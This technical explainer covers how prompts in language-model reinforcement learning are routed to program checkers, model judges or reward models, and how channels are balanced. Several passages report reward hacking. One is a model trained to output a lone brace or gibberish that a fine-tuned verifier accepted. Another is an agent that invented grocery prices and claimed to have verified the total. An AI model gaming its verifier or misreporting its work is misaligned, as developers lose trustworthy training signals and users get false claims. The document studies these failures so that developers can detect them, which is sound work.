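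When the trusted judge is a program or a model, it can rate every answer, so the developer can use the data more efficiently. If the verifier ranks $S$ answers to a prompt from worst to best, the $i$-th answer ranks highest in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{S}{n}$ possible groups of $n$. Weighting each answer's rating by that fraction and summing gives the average rating of the top-ranked answer across all possible groups. Aouad and colleagues used this estimator with 8,192 answers per prompt. They also reused these answers to imitate reinforcement learning, weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{\beta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the verifier's score and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization. The peaks followed the same pattern with both methods.

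A curve that rises and levels off suggests random errors, and one that turns down suggests that the highest scores go to bad answers. The shape also depends on whether the verifier gives graded scores or only pass or fail. In the earlier example, the model writes 5% of its answers in a style that is always wrong but always accepted. The other 95% are right 40% of the time, and the verifier judges them correctly. The table shows how often the chosen answer is right if the verifier gives all accepted answers the same score, and if it scores the bad style highest.

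| Answers to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 38% | 60% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Graded, bad style highest | 38% | 58% | 71% | 65% | 44% | 4% |

The graded verifier's flaw is visible by $n=8$. Training on the pass-or-fail verifier could still collapse, as in the earlier example, even though that verifier looks excellent here. It looks excellent because the developer picks at random among accepted answers, and most of those are right. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the developer should read the accepted answers that the trusted judge rejects and look for something they have in common.

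The probe can also underestimate how useful a verifier is for training. Hou found that random errors harmed choosing among answers far more than they harmed training, so a disappointing plateau is a weak reason to reject a verifier whose mistakes look random.

The probe is most likely to miss behaviour that the model hardly ever shows yet. A style that appears in one answer out of 10,000 has about a 47% chance of appearing among the 6,400 answers, and even then it would affect only one prompt in 100. Training could still spread that style, so the developer can repeat the probe on answers from the model partway through training. If the curve has begun to turn down since the last check, that is a reason to stop before the model's average quality falls.

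## Sending each prompt to a rule-based checker or a learned reward model

The best-of-n probe tests one verifier on one kind of prompt, but developers usually train a model on many kinds at once. A batch may contain a maths problem, a coding task, a question about a feverish child and a request for a short story. No single verifier suits all of them, so the developer needs a routing rule, which assigns each prompt to a verifier. A verifier and the prompts it scores form a channel.

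### From prompt to reward

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical pipeline.

1. A prompt arrives with metadata: its domain, its source dataset, and the material a check needs, such as an answer key, test cases or a reference answer.
2. A rule picks the channel. For maths, a program compares the final answer with the key, using algebra software to recognize equivalent expressions. For code, a program runs the tests. For precise instructions, such as "use exactly three paragraphs", one function checks each constraint. For general chat, a language model with 32 billion parameters judges the answer, with a reference answer if the prompt has one.
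3. The model being trained writes a group of answers, and the channel's verifier scores them.
4. Every channel reports its scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Maths and instruction prompts earn exactly 0 or 1, while the chat judge can give anything in between.
5. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and discards groups in which all the scores are equal, because they can't affect the update.
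6. The remaining groups from all channels go into a common batch, which produces a single update.

The main run used about 30,000 maths prompts, 30,000 instruction prompts, 23,000 coding prompts and 21,000 chat prompts.

Lambert and colleagues' earlier pipeline, which introduced the term RLVR, was simpler. Each prompt's source dataset determined how its answer was checked, and a program could score the answers for all three datasets. Open-ended prompts were handled in an earlier stage of training on preferences. Two reports from 2026 describe more elaborate designs. *Step 3.5 Flash*, from the Chinese company StepFun, covers a general model with 196 billion parameters. *AgentOmnia*, from Huawei Cloud, covers a model that uses software tools to complete tasks for consumers, businesses and employees.

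| | Lambert and colleagues | *Olmo 3* | *Step 3.5 Flash* | *AgentOmnia* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for routing | Source dataset | Domain, and whether a reference answer exists | Domain | Metadata for each task |
| Answers with a key | Program | Program | Model for science and maths, program for logic | Program, with a model as backup |
| Code | None in this stage | Tests | Tests, with partial credit | Not a separate channel |
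| Open-ended answers | None in this stage | Model judge | Comparison with a fixed answer, or a rubric for reports | Rubric |
| Scores | 0 or 10 | 0 to 1 | Verdicts, partial credit and win rates | 0 or 1 |

All four systems route prompts by labels assigned in advance, not by a measured index of verifiability. *Olmo 3* comes closest to using such an index when selecting chat prompts. The developers had GPT-4.1 rewrite a set of prompts and extract a reference answer for each. A smaller model then answered each prompt eight times, and the developers scored how closely its answers matched the reference. They removed prompts with an average match below 0.1 or above 0.8. A low match can mean that the reference is wrong, that many different answers would be good, or that the question is too hard for the smaller model. The filter treats all three cases alike, although only the first two are reasons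 to send the prompt to a different grader.

### Rules or models for answers with a key

Even when an answer key exists, the developer has to decide whether a program or a language model should compare answers with it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used maths-checking programs on answers that GPT-4o had labelled right or wrong. Those labels agreed closely with human judgments (κ of 0.93). More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% of right answers on average. They might reject "180 minutes" when the key was "3 hours", for example. They accepted 78% of right answers on the hardest of the four maths datasets, and one of them accepted only 47% on a set of general science questions. The programs rejected more right answers from stronger models, because those models solved problems whose answers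 were harder to match.

A hybrid verifier can recover some of these answers. The program checks every answer, and a language model rechecks those that the program rejects. Huang and colleagues used different hybrids to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 41.0 on six maths tests before training.

| Verifier | Best average score | What happened to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 55.0 | Stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts |
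| Program, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | Stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts |
| Program, then the same model fine-tuned to verify answers | 55.6 | Rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's scores eventually fell steeply |

Using the general model as the verifier added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The fine-tuned version was the better verifier before training began, but the run that used it collapsed. The model being trained learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the fine-tuned verifier accepted these answers.

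J, the share of the true signal that a verifier passes on, is almost the same for all three verifiers, so it would not have shown the developer that one of them would ruin the run. Suppose the program accepts 92% of right answers and no wrong ones, and 72% of all answers are right, which roughly fits the figures that Huang and colleagues report. J is then 0.92 for the program alone, 0.91 with the general model and 0.92 with the fine-tuned one.

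Putting a precise program in front of the model offered no protection, because a hybrid accepts an answer if either part accepts it. The program rejected the gibberish, which then went to the model, and the model accepted it. A hybrid therefore accepts any wrong answer that its model accepts, unless the developer also requires the program to confirm some minimal property, such as the presence of a mathematical expression.

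Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted empty symbols as an answer 29.5% of the time. The general model accepted them 23.6% of the time, yet the training run that used it went well. The researchers suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover the trick. If so, the test found a weakness that may matter only when a stronger model is trained, and a successful small run is poor evidence that the verifier is safe.

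Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning were much harder to fool. One with 3 billion parameters accepted empty symbols 0.2% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. They argue that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunities to influence the verifier. But this verifier was also twice the size of the one that failed and had different training data, so the lack of written reasoning may not fully explain the result.

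*Step 3.5 Flash* is more favourable to models as verifiers. On science and maths, training with a 120-billion-parameter model as verifier gave results 2.0% better on average than training with a standard rule-based program. This may be partly because the model can recognize a right answer in another format and is instructed to reject answers with faulty reasoning, even if the final answer matches the key.

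The comparison lasted 450 steps, about when the verifier in the other study began to fail. Steps in the two training setups are not equivalent, and the StepFun verifier was about 80 times as large as the one that failed. Still, a result after 450 steps can't show whether the model would eventually have learned to fool the verifier. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that also handles images, uses the same verifier and gives another reason for choosing it, that it is much more robust than string matching when the answer key is noisy or imperfect.

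### Turning an open-ended prompt into checkable parts

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever possible. A program gives the same answer the same score every time at almost no cost, the developer can work out what it rewards, and it is harder to exploit than a reward model.

One way to follow this advice is to split a prompt into requirements and check each separately. Suppose a user asks for a packing list that has at most ten items, includes medicine and avoids the word "travel". A judge that gives one overall verdict has to decide how to score an answer that meets only two of these requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* gives that answer 2/3, while the instruction channel in *Olmo 3* would give it 0. Partial credit helps early in training, when no attempt meets every requirement, because all-or-nothing scoring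 would give every attempt the same score. But a model can get a steady 2/3 while always ignoring the hardest requirement.

Partial credit for a single criterion is more doubtful. StepFun's judge for research reports marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle grade often didn't match experts' preferences, so the developers converted the three grades into two. They report that training then moved faster towards what experts preferred.

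The criteria and the judge also need checking. Before training, *AgentOmnia* uses a language model to remove criteria that are ambiguous, contradict one another or bundle several requirements together. It then tests whether candidate judges would push training in the right direction, because average error can be misleading.

| Judge | Scores given | Average error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
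| Generous | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.30 | Same as with correct scores |
| Indifferent | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | None |
| Reversed | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.15 | Favours the worse answers |

The generous judge has the largest error but is the only useful one, because training compares each answer's score with its group's average. The developers therefore measure whether a judge ranks the answers in a group correctly, puts each on the right side of the average, keeps the differences between scores the right size, and gives the same answers the same scores each time.

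They also measure accuracy on easy and hard criteria separately. If 80% of the criteria are easy ones such as format, a judge that is right on 95% of those and 60% of the hard ones has an overall accuracy of 88%. The harmonic mean of 95% and 60% is 74%, which better reflects the judge's weakness on hard criteria. A judge has to reach a minimum on every measure, so a high score on one can't make up for a failure on another. A composite index of verifiability could also set a minimum for each of its measures.

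For the remaining qualities, which nobody can write down as criteria, StepFun uses a reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates how likely the answer is to beat the reference. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this estimate into a win rate between 0 and 1. The reward model lowers the estimate for excessive length, and an answer with invented citations or overconfident claims gets 0 however well it is written.

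### What happens when the channels are swapped

Routing assumes that each kind of prompt needs its own kind of reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested part of this assumption by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of prompts and rewards. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use AI judges to score open-ended answers.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
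|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Maths prompts, verifier | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Sending maths prompts to the reward model did not measurably lower maths scores, and it improved open-ended answers more than sending them to the verifier did. The model trained only on chat prompts gained about as much in maths as the other two. With 500 test problems, each maths score has a standard error of about two points, so the three trained models are effectively tied in maths.

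A reward model may be a better default than the design of the routing systems implies. Or the maths gains may have come mostly from general habits, such as finishing an answer in the right format, and had little to do with which answers were right. The study found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but these models are small and their maths gains are modest. The AI judges may also favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model, which would inflate the last two columns. A reward model is most likely to cause trouble under longer or stronger optimization, as in the over-optimization experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

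The results support the other half of the routing rule more clearly. Training with a verifier barely changed open-ended quality, so a developer who wants better chat answers needs to reward those answers in training. Doing so may improve coding less, however. On a test of short Python problems, the model trained on chat prompts scored 51.6, about the same as before training (51.4), while the other trained models scored 54.4 to 56.6.

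### Prompts in the wrong channel

A domain label can put very different prompts in the same channel. "What temperature counts as a fever in a newborn?" and "My baby has a fever, what should I do?" are both medical questions. A model can check answers to the first against the correct one, 38°C, but the second needs a rubric. An exact-match program given both would reject "100.4°F" for the first, although it is the same temperature, and nearly every answer to the second.

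The harm depends on the direction of the mistake. If an exact-match program rejects every answer to an open-ended question, all the scores are equal and the pipeline discards the group, wasting only computing time. The damage is greater if the program accepts some answers for a superficial reason. For example, checking for "38" in answers to the second question would train the model to mention the number, whatever advice it gives. If the developer instead sends a factual question to a preference reward model, a fluent wrong answer may score higher than a clumsy right one.

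The documented systems reduce these errors by filtering. StepFun's developers remove open-ended prompts that have no unique final answer from the pool for verifiable rewards. The *Olmo 3* developers removed prompts about code and maths from their chat prompts by hand. A developer can estimate how many mistakes remain by having a person sort a random sample. If 6 of 200 prompts are in the wrong channel, the estimated error rate is about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

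In *AgentOmnia*, the router can send an answer to a program, a rubric or both. If the program fails to run, a language model judges the answer instead. A program that runs normally but wrongly rejects "100.4°F" doesn't trigger this backup, whereas Huang and colleagues' hybrid would send that answer to the model. If some kind of answer reliably crashes the program, and the backup judge is more lenient than the program, training will favour answers that cause crashes. The developer can detect this by tracking how often the backup runs, since the rate should not rise during training.

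An answer can earn an undeserved reward even when its prompt goes to the right grader. *AgentOmnia* used a language model to audit high-scoring attempts. In one, the agent had invented prices for groceries that were missing from the list and claimed to have verified the total. In another, the agent chose the best possible supplier plan without doing the work to show that it was the best. A program that compares only final plans can't distinguish this lucky guess from a careful solution.

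### Keeping one channel from dominating

Scoring the channels on the same 0-to-1 scale does not give them equal influence. Suppose four of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and a judge scores four of eight short stories 0.74 and the other four 0.66. The table shows how far the better answers score above their group's average under three scoring schemes.

| Scoring | Maths problem | Short story |
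|---|---|---|
| Maths scored 0 or 10, story 0 to 1 | +5 | +0.04 |
| Both on a scale from 0 to 1 | +0.5 | +0.04 |
| Both divided by the spread of scores in the group | +1 | +1 |

With the first scheme, each maths answer affects the model's update 125 times as strongly as each story does. With a common scale the ratio is still 12.5, because the judge gave all the stories similar scores. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the combined update but don't correct this imbalance between prompts.

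*AgentOmnia* divides by the spread, which gives both prompts the same influence on training. But a difference of 0.08 between stories then counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If the judge's score for the same story varies by 0.05 from one reading to the next, much of that 0.08 is noise, and dividing amplifies it. *Olmo 3* doesn't divide, because doing so gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts earn the same score, such as very easy or very hard ones.

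A compromise is to divide by the channel's typical spread, measured over many recent groups. If stories usually have a spread of 0.08, the group in the table would get a push of 0.5, half the usual strength for a story. Groups whose responses get similar scores from the judge would still count for less than others in the same channel.

The developer can also change how many answers each channel contributes. In each round, StepFun's system generates 4,096 answers to reasoning prompts, 4,096 to preference prompts and 1,024 to tool-use prompts. *Olmo 3* uses roughly equal amounts of data from each domain, with slightly more maths and instruction following, because those seemed the most effective in training runs on each dataset alone. Correcting a 12.5-fold difference by changing only the number of answers would require 12.5 times as many stories as maths problems, so the developer would usually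 need to adjust the scores as well.

### Gains in one domain and losses in another

Channels can interfere with each other even when they are balanced, because every update changes the same parameters. In Lambert and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, the last stage of training improved scores on word problems but lowered the average on six safety tests from 87.2 to 85.5. Some runs scored higher than the released version on word problems and instruction following but tended to do worse on the other tests, so the developers chose the final version partly for its overall performance.

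*Olmo 3* rewarded four domains at once, and its 7-billion-parameter model still had mixed results. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Python functions (HumanEval+) | 91.4 | 89.9 |
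| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME 2024) | 74.6 | 71.6 |

The score on Python functions fell even though coding had its own channel with reliable tests. Another channel did not necessarily cause the drop, since small benchmarks are noisy and the score on the 2025 edition of AIME rose from 62.7 to 64.6. To find out whether one channel lowers scores in another, a developer would have to repeat the run without the suspected channel, and few can afford to do that for each one.

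The penalty for drifting from the starting model is one defence, but the two projects disagree about whether it is needed. Lambert and colleagues found that average scores usually fell as they relaxed it. *Olmo 3* removed it entirely and reports no over-optimization or instability. One possible reason for the difference is that Lambert and colleagues saw the fall in experiments that rewarded only word problems, so nothing in the reward protected other skills. *Olmo 3* trained on a mixture of four domains, and the rewards for the other domains may partly replace the penalty.

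StepFun avoids some of the conflict by training separate experts. It argues that training one general model on everything often sacrifices skill in particular domains. StepFun first trains an expert in each domain with reinforcement learning, then filters the experts' answers and uses them as demonstrations for one combined model. This delays mixing the rewards until the model already has most of the skills, but it requires extra training runs.

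### A routing rule for the five tasks

A developer can route prompts using the measures from the earlier sections instead of domain labels. Suppose the developer has a month and wants to train on 2,000 prompts for each of the five tasks, with eight answers to each prompt. That makes 16,000 answers per task, so people can check only a sample. The developer applies the routing rule by answering these questions in order.

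1. Will the truth be known before the deadline? If not, replace the prompt with one about the past, or drop it.
2. Is there a key or test suite, or can the developer afford to create one? If so, use a program. Have a person or a strong model check a sample of the rejected answers, and add a model check if more than 5% of right answers fail.
3. Does the prompt have one right answer that people might word in many ways? If so, have a model compare answers with a reference.
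4. Do two experts agree on at least 75% of answers, with a κ of at least 0.4? If so, use a rubric and a model judge.
5. Otherwise, use a preference reward model.

The 75% in the fourth question is a judgment call. If experts make mistakes independently, it corresponds to a J of about 0.7. The minimum for κ excludes criteria on which experts agree only because nearly every answer passes, as happened with the two doctors who marked whether advice was in plain English.

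| Task | Deciding measure | Channel | Main risk to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | Key exists, verdict in seconds | Program, then a model for rejected answers | Nonsense that fools the model |
| Code | Tests exist | Program | Wrong programs that pass |
| Medical answer | Experts agree 80% of the time | Rubric written by experts, model judge | Judge's errors on the hard criteria |
| Forecast | Truth up to two years away | Program, on past events | Later information that leaks in |
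| Short story | Experts agree 58% of the time | Preference reward model | Over-optimization |

The order of the questions matters for the forecast. The forecast scores well on agreement and cost, so a rule that started with either one would send it to a program, and the first reward could take up to two years to arrive.

Whether a rule-based checker can grade a coding prompt depends on whether tests already exist. Writing tests by hand for the 2,000 prompts, at $100 each, would cost $200,000. *Olmo 3* used a model to write many of its tests, ran them against a sample solution, discarded the tests the solution failed and kept only problems where it had passed more than 80% of them. This is much cheaper, but if the solution is wrong, the remaining tests may accept the same mistakes. A developer who can't get sound tests should move the prompt down the list.

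The expert–novice gap determines whose judgments the channel needs, not which channel to use. For medical answers the gap is 0.15, so experts should write the rubric and check the judge. A cheap model can then judge all 16,000 answers for a few dollars. For stories the gap is 0.02, so ordinary readers can supply the comparisons for the reward model.

The result also depends on the thresholds. If the developer required 85% agreement, the medical answer would go to the preference model. It would be better to apply the threshold to each criterion separately. Experts may agree 95% of the time on whether an answer names the warning signs and only 60% of the time on whether it is reassuring enough. The first criterion can stay in the rubric, and the developer can drop the second or leave it to a preference model.

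A story prompt can also use both channels. If the user asks for a story of under a thousand words, a program can check the length and a reward model can score the story. If the two scores are added, the weights decide whether a dull story of the right length beats a brilliant one that is ten words too long. Multiplying the win rate by a pass-or-fail length check avoids the choice of weights, since a story over the limit earns 0 and the rest keep their win rate. StepFun's zero reward for invented citations works the same way.
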